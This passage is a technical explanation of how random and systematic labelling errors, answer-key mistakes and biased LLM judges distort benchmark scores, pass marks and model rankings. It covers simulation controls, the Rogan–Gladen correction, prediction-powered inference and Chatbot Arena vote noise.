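Suppose the 1,000 items in the example are true/false questions. Both models are right on 750 of them, only A on 90, only B on 50, and neither on 110. Changing an answer in the key now reverses both models' results on that question, which changes the gap between them only on the 140 questions where they disagree. With 20% of the key flipped, B overtakes A in fewer than 1% of copies, compared with 8.5% when the verdicts flip independently. At 30%, the figures are about 6% and 21%.

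Chambon, Roziere and colleagues (2025) measured the same effect on a real benchmark in *BigO(Bench)*, which tests whether models understand how a program's running time and memory use grow with the size of its input. In one task, models predict this growth for existing programs, so all models share an answer key. When the researchers corrupted 15% of the key at random, the gap between two models' running-time scores varied with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. When they drew separate errors for each model, the standard deviation was 1.52 points. Across all the settings they tried, treating shared errors as independent made the standard deviation 1.8 to 3.0 times larger.

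Shared errors can still favor one model. Chambon and colleagues also moved the correct answers for memory use one step down, toward slower growth. Llama 4 Scout's score rose by 5%, while the scores of the other eleven models fell by up to 6.7%, and 9 of the 66 pairs of models changed order. Nearly 60% of Llama 4 Scout's wrong answers had been one step too low, so the shift made many of them count as correct. In the eleven other settings in the main test, no more than 3 pairs changed order. Random replacement changed the order of no pairs for memory prediction, so a test using only that method would have missed these reversals.

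### Flipping a fixed number or each entry by chance

Analysts commonly apply a noise rate of 20% to 1,000 entries in one of two ways. They flip each entry with probability 0.2, which changes about 200 entries but sometimes 180 or 220, or they flip exactly 200 entries chosen at random. Budach and colleagues corrupt a fixed share of category labels.

Flipping each verdict by chance and flipping a fixed number of verdicts give the same average scores but different reversal rates. If the analyst flips exactly 200 of each model's verdicts in the example, B overtakes A in about 3% of copies instead of 8.5%. Neither model can then have more errors than the other, which removes one way B can get ahead. Independent errors vary in number, so flipping each verdict by chance is right for random corruption. Flipping a fixed number suits questions such as what would happen if exactly 200 verdicts were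 wrong.

When entries have more than two possible values, the analyst must also decide whether to replace an entry with a *different* value, as Budach and colleagues do, or with a random value that may happen to be the same. If a vote can go to the first model, the second or neither, and the analyst replaces 10% of votes with one of the three at random, a third of the replacements change nothing, so the actual noise rate is 6.7%.

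The form of the noise can also lower the share of verdicts that actually change. In one test, Chambon and colleagues aimed to corrupt 15% of verdicts but changed only 6.1%, partly because a program already in the lowest class cannot move down a step. They report both rates. Given only the 15% target, a reader would overestimate how much noise the conclusion survived.

### How many copies and which rates

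The measured reversal rate is an estimate. If the true rate is r and the analyst makes R copies, its standard error is √(r(1 − r)/R). With 1,000 copies and a reversal rate of 9%, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. Estimating a rate of 0.8% with a standard error of 0.1 points takes about 8,000 copies.

If the analyst cannot estimate the rate in advance, they can safely assume r = 50%, where the standard error is largest. *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation* uses this worst case to plan a simulation in medical research, where keeping the standard error within 0.5 percentage points requires at least 10,000 runs. Corrupting a stored record usually takes little computation, so there is little reason to stop at a few hundred copies unless each one requires a slow statistical fit. The rate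 may still be above zero when no reversals appear, and the section on certification gives the bounds.

Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise researchers to set the random seed once, at the start, and store the state of the random-number generator at the beginning of every repetition. Anyone can then recreate a single unusual copy without rerunning the rest. They also warn against choosing the starting states by advancing the generator one number at a time. If every repetition uses four random numbers, the second will reuse three of the first one's four. The copies are then far from independent, and the standard error above is too small. Repetitions that run in parallel need separate streams of random numbers for the same reason.

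Testing several noise rates is more informative than testing one, because it shows how far off the estimated rate could be before the conclusion became unreliable. Chambon and colleagues mark two measured rates on their curves. For the prediction task, they used 15%, the tested rate closest to the 16% of cases in which their automatic labels for running time disagreed with human ones. For another task, where models write their own programs, they used 3%, because repeated measurements of the same program gave the same result about 97% of the time. The 3% rate covers only errors that vary between runs. They argue that the labeling system's consistent mistakes are the same for every model and so mostly cancel in a comparison, but the case of Llama 4 Scout shows that this is not guaranteed. They also tested the second task at 15%, and again no more than 3 of 66 pairs changed order.

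Making the sweep *nested*, so that the entries corrupted at 10% are also corrupted at 20%, gives smoother curves because differences between neighboring rates no longer come from different draws. Budach and colleagues do this by fixing the seed. When each entry flips by chance, the analyst can draw one random number between 0 and 1 for each entry and flip the entry at every noise rate above that number. The analyst still needs to repeat the whole sweep with many seeds, since one unusual draw now affects every rate.

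Sampling error alone can also reorder models, so a test that combines corruption with a bootstrap has to separate the two effects. Chambon and colleagues ran 1,000 rounds of three experiments. The first resampled the problems, the second corrupted the labels, and the third did both. In each round, the first and third experiments used the same resampled problems, so any difference between them came from the corruption. For programs written by the models, 3% noise in the verdicts produced a standard deviation about one seventeenth as large as resampling the problems did. For predictions with 15% noise, it was 58% as large for running time and 72% as large for memory. More accurate labels would therefore reduce the uncertainty in the first task only slightly, and adding problems would reduce it much more.

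### Measuring changes in a ranking

*Kendall's tau* compares two rankings of the same n models by looking at every pair. If C pairs are in the same order in both rankings and D pairs are in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2).

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated ones about 0. When there are no ties, the share of pairs that changed order is (1 − τ)/2. *Pinned and Still Unstable* compared rankings from a Gemini judge with those from two Claude Sonnet judges and found taus between 0.42 and 0.64, which means the judges disagreed about the order of 18% to 29% of the pairs.

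Tau gives every pair equal weight, but decisions often depend on only one or two pairs. Swapping the top two models in a ranking of ten changes the winner but still gives a tau of 0.96. An analyst whose conclusion is "A is the best model" should therefore report how often A loses first place, with tau as a supplement. The average tau over the copies can hide a few very different rankings, so the 5th percentile of tau is also worth reporting.

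Rankings from small samples disagree even without label errors, so a tau below 1 needs to be compared with a baseline. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a tool that retrieves benchmark items to show what a benchmark measures, estimates this baseline by repeatedly drawing two independent samples of the same size and comparing the rankings they produce. If two such samples typically have a tau of 0.85, a tau of 0.95 under injected noise means that label errors change the ranking less than the choice of questions does.

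### The record is already noisy

The original record contains errors before the analyst adds any. Suppose these errors flipped each pass/fail entry with probability ρ₀, and the analyst flips each entry again with probability ρ. An entry ends up wrong if exactly one of the two rounds flips it, which happens with probability

ρ₀(1 − ρ) + ρ(1 − ρ₀) = ρ₀ + ρ − 2ρ₀ρ.

Two rounds at 5% give 9.5% rather than 10%, because the second round repairs a few of the errors from the first.

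The test therefore measures sensitivity to extra noise. A reversal rate of 8.5% at ρ = 20% does not mean that B has an 8.5% chance of being better than A. If the record already had 5% symmetric noise, the best estimate of A's true lead would be 40/0.9, about 44 items, so the original errors would have made the lead look smaller than it was. SIMEX, explained in the section on capability trends, uses the effect of added noise to estimate what the result would be if the data had no errors.

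With class-conditional noise, confusing the two questions can push the results in the wrong direction. The judge from the previous section passed 900 responses and failed 100, and a recheck suggested that 5% of the passes and 10% of the fails were wrong. To explore what the truth might be, the analyst can flip the recorded verdicts at those rates. Each copy is then a possible version of the correct record, and the copies contain 865 passes on average, the estimated true number. To see what more errors of this kind would do, the analyst can instead apply the judge's false-positive rate of 33% and false-negative rate of 1.2%, estimated from the same recheck, to the recorded verdicts. This simulates a second round of judging errors, and the average rises to about 923 passes.

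Rerunning a real judge also adds errors, and the analyst doesn't have to assume what form they take. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, a Gemini judge changed 4.9% of its verdicts on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 user prompts, but the set of top models was the same in all ten runs at every cutoff. The two Sonnet judges were less stable, and their top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs. Evaluators with such reruns can compare them with the simulation. If simulated independent flips at the measured rate change the conclusion far less often than the reruns do, the real errors are probably not independent.

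### Controls

A programming mistake can easily make a conclusion look robust. For example, the code might corrupt a copy of the record but score the original. Two checks catch most such mistakes. First, with no noise added, the code must reproduce the published result exactly. Dong and colleagues recomputed every answer in their key from the unaltered ratings and found no mismatches. Second, flipping each pass/fail entry with a probability of 50% leaves no information about the original values, so A and B should each win about half the time. If A still wins 70% of copies, some part of the calculation is using uncorrupted data.

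The error rate at which the data lose all information depends on the kind of entry. It is 50% for entries with two possible values. For entries with four possible answers it is 75%, because replacing every entry with one of the four at random changes 75% of them on average. With class-conditional noise, all information disappears when the false-positive and false-negative rates add up to 100%, because the judge then passes correct and wrong answers equally often.

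Another useful control is a simulated respondent whose true bias is known. Dong and colleagues had concluded that most models were too reluctant to use tools, and they wanted to check whether rating errors could have produced this result. They simulated respondents with no bias and tested them with the same injected errors. In 7,500 corrupted copies of the data, none of these respondents appeared reluctant by as much as one point on the scale, and most looked slightly too eager. Rating errors of the kind they tested would therefore have made the models seem less reluctant than they were. Only one model, which had started almost neutral, changed from reluctant to eager.

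The results should also get worse as the noise increases. *Noise-Response Calibration* (Khomiakov and Frellsen, 2026) uses this expectation to test whether an LLM judge is fit for a task. The protocol adds noise to the judge's inputs rather than its verdicts, either by adding random amounts to the numbers in a table or by introducing typing errors and removing words in a text. The judge does the task five times at each of several noise levels. To pass, a straight line fitted to its accuracy must have a statistically significant downward slope. GPT-5-mini passed on all four text datasets, but on tasks that used tables it passed only 49 of 138 classification tasks and 5 of 21 regression tasks.

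A judge whose accuracy stays the same while its inputs turn to nonsense may be relying on something else, such as memorized data. It may also have been close to guessing already, which leaves little room to get worse. Accuracy was generally lower on the datasets where the judge failed the test. Khomiakov and Frellsen add that a pass applies only to the type of noise tested. When the analyst corrupts verdicts instead of inputs, the expected decline is often known in advance. In the example with A and B, the average lead at a noise rate of 20% must be close to 24 items, and if it isn't, there is a mistake in the code.

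### Common faults

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) reports the new ranks of three models out of 64 after 1%, 5% or 10% of 55,000 votes were replaced with random ones. Llama-2-13b-chat ranked 39th originally, then 39th, 41st and 34th as the noise increased. The paper gives one rank for each rate, without the number of random draws or a measure of spread. The changes in rank could therefore be due to the amount of noise or to chance in which votes were replaced and how, particularly as the three models together appeared in less than 10% of the data. A thousand draws at each rate would have shown which explanation was right.

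Adding random noise to the final scores is quicker than corrupting thousands of entries, but the result has little to do with errors in the record. Suppose "10% noise" means a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of each model's score. A's score of 84% then has a standard deviation of 8.4 points and B's score of 80% has one of 8 points, so B comes out ahead about 37% of the time. Flipping 10% of the verdicts puts B ahead in only 0.8% of copies, because errors in 1,000 separate entries mostly cancel. Flipping verdicts also reduces A's average lead from 40 items to 32, while noise in the final scores leaves it at 40.

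**An evaluator can choose a noise rate that favors the result.** To show that A is better, they can report that A stayed ahead in 99% of copies at a noise rate of 10% and leave out the 78% at 30%. Both figures are correct, but only rechecking the entries can show which one applies. The noise rate therefore has to come from that recheck, and the evaluator should fix it before running the test and publish the results for every rate tested.

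## Accuracy scores and pass marks under random errors

In the worked example, flipping 10% of the verdicts cut model A's expected lead from 40 items to 32. Any gap between two scores shrinks in the same proportion, as the formula for symmetric noise shows. For a model with a true accuracy of a, the expected score is the share of right answers whose verdicts stayed as they were plus the share of wrong answers whose verdicts flipped:

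a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a)ρ = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a.

For two models with accuracies a and b, the ρ at the front cancels and the expected gap between their scores is (1 − 2ρ)(a − b). This has the same sign as a − b whenever ρ is below one half, so the better model still scores higher on average.

Testing on more items can make up for the smaller gap. The standard error of a score falls with the square root of the number of items, so if the gap shrinks to 1 − 2ρ of its original size, a test needs about 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many items to detect it as reliably. At a noise rate (ρ) of 10%, that is 1.56 times as many. This assumes that the flips don't change how much the scores vary, which is true only for models near 50% accuracy, where pass/fail results already vary as much as they can. For two models near 90% whose mistakes are unrelated, the flips also add variation, which raises the factor to 2.56.

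### Pass marks

A larger sample doesn't help with a pass mark, because the noise moves the score and leaves the mark where it was. If the mark is c, a system's expected score reaches it only if its true accuracy is at least

(c − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ).

With 5% symmetric noise, a system needs a true accuracy of 88.9% to reach a pass mark of 85% on average. Even a perfect system has an expected score of only 95%, so on average it would miss a mark of 96%. A system with a true accuracy of 87% should pass at 85%, but its expected score is 83.3%. With 100 items it passes by luck about 37% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never passes.

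This shift also affects the reversal rate. Suppose the record shows 870 passes in 1,000, and the analyst flips 5% of the verdicts. The average copy has 833 passes, so about 99% of the copies fall below the mark. But if the original record already had 5% noise, the best estimate of the true accuracy is 91.1%, which is further above the mark than the recorded 87%. When the conclusion is "the system passes", the analyst should report the average shift next to the reversal rate, because a high reversal rate may only mean that the noise pulls every score toward 50%.

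### Errors in a shared answer key

Suppose each question in a multiple-choice test has k options, and with probability ρ the key shows one of the k − 1 wrong options, chosen at random. A right answer earns credit only if the key is right. A wrong answer earns credit only if the key is wrong in exactly the same way, which has a probability of ρ/(k − 1) if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the key's. The expected score is

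(1 − ρ)a + (1 − a)ρ/(k − 1) = ρ/(k − 1) + a(1 − ρk/(k − 1)).

With two options, this formula is the same as the one for flipped verdicts. With four options and 10% of the key wrong (ρ = 0.1), score gaps between models shrink to 87% of their size, compared with 80% for two options, because a wrong answer is less likely to match a wrong key. The highest expected score for a model that is always right is still 1 − ρ.

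In the worked example, errors in a shared true/false key reversed the models' order less often than independent errors in the verdicts, although both kinds of error shrink the gap between the models' scores by the same amount. Independent errors cause more reversals because they create new disagreements between the models, which add random variation to the gap. The table shows how many times more items an evaluator would need to separate these models, assuming they disagree on 14% of true/false questions.

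| Noise rate ρ | Share of the gap that remains | Items needed, errors in the key | Items needed, errors in the verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 1.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 10% | 80% | 1.6 times | 3.0 times |
| 20% | 60% | 2.8 times | 7.4 times |
| 30% | 40% | 6.3 times | 20 times |

### Judges that make one kind of mistake more often

Most judges don't err equally in both directions. Let θ be the true share of responses in some class, such as correct answers or harmful responses. Write q₁ for the judge's sensitivity, now the share of that class it recognizes, and q₀ for its *specificity*, which is one minus the false-positive rate. The formula for the expected recorded share then becomes

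θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀) = θ(q₀ + q₁ − 1) + 1 − q₀.

The factor q₀ + q₁ − 1 is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are independent of the truth. If the judge has the same error rates for two models, the expected gap between their measured scores is J times the true gap.

Whether the recorded share is too high or too low depends on the true share. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. This judge overrates models with a true accuracy below 75% and underrates those above it. When the true share is very small, nearly all responses belong to the other class, so even a low rate of false alarms can account for most of the recorded share.

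Consider a constructed example in which a safety test allows at most 5% harmful responses. The system's true rate is 2%, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. In 1,000 responses, the expected counts are:

| | Judge flags as harmful | Judge clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The recorded rate is 6.7%, so the system fails a test it should have passed. Nearly three quarters of the flagged responses are harmless. A system that never produced anything harmful would have an expected rate of exactly 5%, so it would fail about half the time. The expected rate for the 2% system would be below the limit only if the judge's specificity were above 96.7%.

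Adding more noise would not reveal this mistake. If the analyst applies the same error rates to the recorded verdicts, the average rate rises to 10.7% and the system fails in practically every copy. The conclusion that the system fails therefore has a reversal rate of zero, even though it is wrong.

Wrongly passing a system is more dangerous than wrongly failing it. If 8% of a system's responses are harmful, a judge that misses half of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones would record a rate of 4.5%, and the system would pass.

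### Correcting the recorded rate

If evaluators know the judge's error rates, they can solve the formula for the true share:

θ̂ = (p̂ + q̂₀ − 1)/(q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1),

where p̂ is the recorded share. In the safety example this gives (0.067 + 0.95 − 1)/0.85 = 2%. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI judges. The error rates come from a *calibration set*, a smaller set of responses that people have labeled and the judge has also rated.

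The corrected rate is uncertain because both the test and the calibration set are samples. With n test responses, and m₁ and m₀ calibration responses that truly belong and don't belong to the class, the variance is approximately

[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + (1 − θ̂)²q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀ + θ̂²q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁] / (q̂₀ + q̂₁ − 1)².

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations on either side of its center, with adjustments for small samples. The analyst first adds one right and one wrong verdict to each calibration class, and 1.92 responses to each side of the recorded count. The analyst then uses the adjusted values to shift the center by 7.68 × [θ̂q̂₁(1 − q̂₁)/m₁ − (1 − θ̂)q̂₀(1 − q̂₀)/m₀], and cuts the interval off at 0% and 100%.

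Suppose people label 100 harmful and 100 harmless responses, and the judge classifies 90 of the harmful ones and 95 of the harmless ones correctly. If the judge then flags 67 of 1,000 test responses, the interval for the true rate of harmful responses runs from 0% to 6.5%, so the evaluator can't tell whether the system meets the 5% limit. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, which is based on five mistakes. If people had labeled 1,000 harmless responses and the judge's error rates were the same, the interval would run from 0% to 4.5%, and the system would pass.

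This division of the labels is close to the best one. Lee and colleagues show that for a fairly accurate judge the interval is shortest when

m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p̂ − 1)√((1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁)),

which is 9.8 here. They suggest labeling about ten responses of each class first, to get a rough idea of the error rates, and then dividing the rest of the budget.

But the evaluator might do better without the judge. If people labeled 1,100 randomly chosen responses from the system and found 22 harmful ones, the interval for the true rate would be 1.3% to 3.0%, much narrower than the corrected one. Lee and colleagues calculated that, even if its verdicts are free and unlimited, a judge that errs equally often in both directions must be right more than 85% of the time to be worth using. A judge that is right 95% of the time helps only if the true share is between about 6% and 94%, so it wouldn't help in tests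 for rare harms. None of the seven judges they tried on votes from Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the much weaker GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### When the correction fails

Lee and colleagues tested the method in simulations with 1,000 test responses, 200 calibration responses and 21 different true accuracies. Intervals based on the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the two kinds of error canceled. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time at every accuracy tested. With real votes from Chatbot Arena, the corrected intervals for six models' win rates contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which is too wide to separate models with similar win rates.

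These results depend on assumptions that an evaluator has to check:

- The human labels are right, or the people have at least agreed on a rule for settling disagreements.
- J is well above zero. The formula divides by J, so any error in the estimates grows as the judge gets worse.
- The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on the test responses as on the calibration set. Longer answers or a different style can change both.

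The proportion of harmful responses can differ between the two sets, however, which is useful when harmful responses are rare and people have to collect them elsewhere. The main alternative, *prediction-powered inference*, doesn't allow this difference. It measures the judge's average error on the calibration set and subtracts it from the recorded share. If half the calibration set in the safety example were harmful, the judge would flag 47.5% of it, 2.5 points too few. The method would then raise the recorded 6.7% to 9.2%, moving it further from the true share.

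When the calibration set is a random sample of the responses under test, prediction-powered inference is a better choice than the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, proved that its variance is smaller in large samples. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the average human label and adjusts it by a multiple λ of the difference between the judge's averages on the calibration and test sets. For a poor judge, the best λ is close to zero, so the estimate is close to the average human label.

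Evaluators often have little evidence that a judge's error rates are constant. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. A GPT-5.4 judge had correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the correction applied those rates to 65,704 pairs. Constant error rates are a stated assumption of the paper. Even if the rates are constant, three mistakes on 94 dissimilar pairs are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 9%.

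The assumption matters most when evaluators compare models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had AI judges grade two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. In biology, Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen's. One judge, Mistral Large, was nearly useless on Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09, but had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models increased that estimated gap to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49.

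The correction could not have fixed the models' ranking. When both models share one sensitivity and one specificity, the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. If J is between 0 and 1, this widens the gap without changing its sign. A shared correction can therefore estimate how far ahead a model is, but if the judge scores the wrong model higher, the correction makes the error look larger and more certain.

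Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ with separate calibration put Gemma ahead by 15 points, which was the right direction but about three times the true gap. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and their difference, ΔJ, with confidence intervals. A ΔJ clearly different from zero rules out a shared correction, but such a correction can still be unsafe when ΔJ is near zero. In mathematics, the intervals for ΔJ included zero and the two models were practically tied. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, depending on the judge, and both intervals for the gap excluded a tie.

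### Do noisy labels harm comparisons?

If random errors shrink the gaps between models without changing their expected order, an evaluator who only wants to know which model is better may not need clean labels. Benchmark makers often collect several labels for each item and use the majority. In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved that, for comparing two classifiers on yes/no questions with a large enough budget, it is better to label more items once each.

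For the same budget, labeling three times as many items once each always helps more than taking the majority of three labels per item. If each label is right with probability q, the expected measured gap between two models is 2q − 1 times the true gap. Taking the majority of three labels multiplies the expected gap by a further 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Labeling three times as many items multiplies the ratio of the gap to its standard error by √3, or about 1.73.

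For example, suppose 20% of labels are wrong, the budget is 900 labels, and the two models have true accuracies of 84% and 80% and disagree on 14% of items. The better model fails to score higher about 3% of the time with one label on each of 900 items, and about 8% of the time with three labels on each of 300 items.

This calculation compares approximations, so the proof needed more exact tools and covers only large budgets. Dorner and Hardt also searched more than four billion combinations of settings numerically and found no exception for small budgets. They don't extend the result to questions with more than two possible answers. It also doesn't apply if new items are expensive or if the evaluator needs to know the accuracy itself. Clean labels are therefore still worth paying for when the evaluator has to compare the accuracy with a pass mark.

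*Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems page on the work of Hardt's group, states that noisy labels are "not a problem for reliable benchmarking". It describes an experiment in which the group built a replacement for ImageNet, a set of carefully hand-labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. They built the replacement, ImageNot, from a noisy web crawl, choosing images only by the text around them. Well-known types of image classifier ranked in exactly the same order on both datasets. This is good evidence that a ranking can stay the same despite a lot of natural noise. Neither dataset has perfect labels, though, so the agreement can't show whether both rankings share an error.

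Northcutt and colleagues compared the rankings of 34 ImageNet models before and after correcting labels. The corrections left the ranking on the whole benchmark largely unchanged, because the images where reviewers had agreed on a different label made up only 2.9% of it. The study is often cited as evidence that correcting labels can reverse a ranking, which happened when the models were compared on those images alone. NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small model, rose from last to first.

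To simulate noisier data, the researchers removed correctly labeled images at random, which raised the share of mislabeled ones. Once that share reached 9%, ResNet-18 scored higher than the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original labels, so someone choosing by those would have picked it.

The scoring method accounts for some of the reversal on the mislabeled images. A model that matches a wrong original label can't also match the corrected one, so a high score under the original labels limits the score under the corrected ones. The choice of images may also have contributed. The researchers used ResNet-50 to find suspicious labels and suggest alternatives, and these are the images where reviewers accepted its suggestion. That selection favors ResNet-50, which rose to second place, and probably similar models.

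The larger models reproduced the wrong labels more often than the smaller ones. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the annotators' habits, or that researchers chose the models' designs because those designs scored well on the flawed labels. The study doesn't establish which explanation is right. Either way, the models' answers are correlated with the label errors, and the formulas for random corruption assume no such correlation.

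Dorner and Hardt's proof allows for some correlation, and its main condition shows where the two findings part. Let A be the share of items that only the better model gets right, B the share that only the worse model gets right, and ρ_A and ρ_B the rates of label errors on those items. On yes/no questions, the expected gap is

(1 − 2ρ_A)A − (1 − 2ρ_B)B.

If ρ_A is no larger than ρ_B, the better model stays ahead on average. But a few errors can reverse the order if they are concentrated on items that only the better model gets right. In the true/false version of the worked example, model A alone is right on 90 questions and model B alone on 50. If the key is wrong on 27 of those 90 questions and correct on all the others, A scores 813 and B scores 827. These errors affect only 2.7% of the key, whereas random errors in 30% of it would put B ahead in 6% of copies.

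Dorner and Hardt note that this could happen if, for example, the worse model trained on part of the test set and learned its wrong labels. The risk is greatest for models that have nearly mastered a benchmark, because only a few questions separate them. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that makes real mistakes on 1% of the questions but has memorized half of the key's wrong answers scores about 96.5%, while a perfect model scores 95%. Small gaps between models may also help explain why DeepSeek-R1 rose so far when reviewers corrected GSM8K, though that result alone doesn't show that its competitors had memorized anything.

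An evaluator can look for such correlation by rechecking the items where two models disagree and comparing the label error rate when only the first model is marked right with the rate when only the second is. If the rates are similar, extra items will improve the comparison more than extra labels. If they differ, more items with the same kind of labels will only make the wrong result look more certain.

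### Benchmarks that average several tasks

Purely random errors can change the expected ranking of models when a benchmark averages several tasks. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, point out that random labels leave the models' expected order within a task unchanged but shrink the gaps between their expected scores, so the task counts for less in the average.

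Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, each a set of yes/no questions, and someone replaces 30% of the labels in task 1 with random ones. Half of the replacements happen to be right, so the noise rate in task 1 is 15%.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clean labels | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Model B, clean labels | 80% | 68% | 74% |
| Model A, noise in task 1 | 78% | 60% | 69% |
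| Model B, noise in task 1 | 71% | 68% | 69.5% |

A is still better at task 1 and B at task 2, but B now has the higher average. Adding more questions would not restore the original order. If both tasks had the same noise rate, the gap between A and B would shrink by the same proportion on each task, and A would stay ahead on average.

Zhang and Hardt searched for the noise levels that would change the rankings of seven benchmarks the most. On OpenLLM, a leaderboard of open-weight language models, 54% of the pairs among the top 100 models changed order, and one model moved about 85 places. On two collections of language tasks, only 11% of pairs (GLUE) and 12% of pairs (SuperGLUE) changed order. Rankings changed most on benchmarks whose tasks disagreed about which models were best. When Zhang and Hardt divided ImageNet into 20 tasks with randomly chosen classes, the tasks largely agreed and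 the ranking was very stable.

These are worst cases, not typical effects of labeling errors. The search could give each task a different noise level and replace 99% of the labels in some of them. To measure the effect of realistic errors, an analyst needs to estimate each task's noise rate separately and inject errors at that rate. Using a single rate for the whole benchmark would hide the problem, at least when all the questions have the same number of options, because every gap would shrink in the same proportion.

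Some benchmarks rank models by how often they beat other models across tasks instead of averaging their scores. Random label errors don't change the expected order within any task, so with enough items they don't change this ranking either. The method's weakness is that the ranking depends on which other models are included. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks in which two models tie for first place until a fourth model is added. One of the two then moves ahead, although their order within every task stays the same.

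## Leaderboards built from votes: random votes and chosen votes

The best-known leaderboard built from votes is Chatbot Arena, which its operators later renamed LMArena and now call Arena. A visitor types a prompt, reads responses from two models, and votes for one or for a tie. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. By February 2026, Arena had more than five million votes.

### From votes to ranks

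The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by estimated strength. The best-fitting strengths make each model's predicted number of wins equal its recorded number. A model that faced strong opponents therefore gets a higher strength than one with the same number of wins against weak opponents. The studies below count a tie as half a win for each side.

In November 2025, LMArena announced a new ranking method, which gives each model a *raw rank*, its position by score, and a *rank spread*, the range of ranks the model could have given every model's confidence interval. "A is first" can therefore mean that A has the highest score or that its rank spread contains only first place. An analyst has to choose which of these to test beforehand, because the second can fail while A still has the highest score.

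### Why random votes compress the ranking

Suppose model A wins a share p of its matches against model B when people vote carefully. If a share λ of the votes come from people who choose at random, the expected recorded win rate is

p′ = (1 − λ)p + λ/2,

so p′ − ½ = (1 − λ)(p − ½). Every win rate moves toward one half by the same proportion. The formula still holds if random voters sometimes choose a tie, because a tie counts as half a win. When there are no ties, 10% random votes correspond to symmetric noise at a rate of 5%.

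The lead in strength that fits the recorded win rate is ln(p′/(1 − p′)). With 10% random votes, it changes as follows:

| True lead in strength | True win rate | Expected recorded win rate | Estimated lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 52.2% | 0.09 |
| 1.0 | 73.1% | 70.8% | 0.89 |
| 3.0 | 95.3% | 90.7% | 2.28 |

Small leads shrink by about 10% and large ones by more. A model that would otherwise lose every match now wins 5% of them on average, so the expected lead in a direct comparison between two models cannot exceed 2.94.

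If every pair of models meets equally often, this compression doesn't change the expected order. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks models by their total wins, and a stronger model still wins more on average. But Chatbot Arena favors new models and pairs whose relative strength is uncertain, and when pairings are uneven, compression can put models in the wrong order.

In an extreme case, four models A, B, C and D have strengths of 3.0, 2.8, 0 and 1.4. Voters compare A only with C, B only with D, and D with both B and C. With 10% random votes, A's estimated lead over C falls from 3.0 to 2.28. B's estimated lead over C is the sum of B's lead over D and D's lead over C. Each of these falls from 1.4 to 1.22, so B's lead over C falls from 2.8 to 2.44. B now ranks above A, and collecting more votes of the same kind would only make the wrong order more certain.

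Models with close scores can also swap places by chance. Most of the research uses a public set of 57,477 votes on 64 models, in which the average model has about 1,800 votes. Suppose two models have that many votes each, have faced other opponents of roughly their own strength, and are separated by 0.03. If an analyst makes many copies of the data and replaces 10% of the votes in each with coin tosses, the lead shrinks to 0.027 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.029 across copies. The two models swap in about 18% of copies. They swap in only about one copy in a thousand if 1% of the votes are random, or if 10% are random but the original lead is 0.1.

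### An early experiment with 55,000 votes

Zhao and colleagues tested random votes on this dataset, treating the original ranking as correct. They tracked three mid-ranked models and ran a second simulation in which every changed vote favored the tracked model.

| Model | Original rank | Rank with 1%, 5% and 10% random votes | Rank with 1%, 5% and 10% votes in its favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21, 20, 21 | 23, 21, 17 |
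| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39, 41, 34 | 36, 32, 28 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38, 38, 41 | 34, 34, 29 |

When 10% of votes were random, one model rose 5 places, another fell 5 and the third did not move. When 10% of votes were cast in a model's favor instead, all three rose, by 4, 11 and 7 places. This difference is expected, because random votes can help or hurt a model, so their effects partly cancel.

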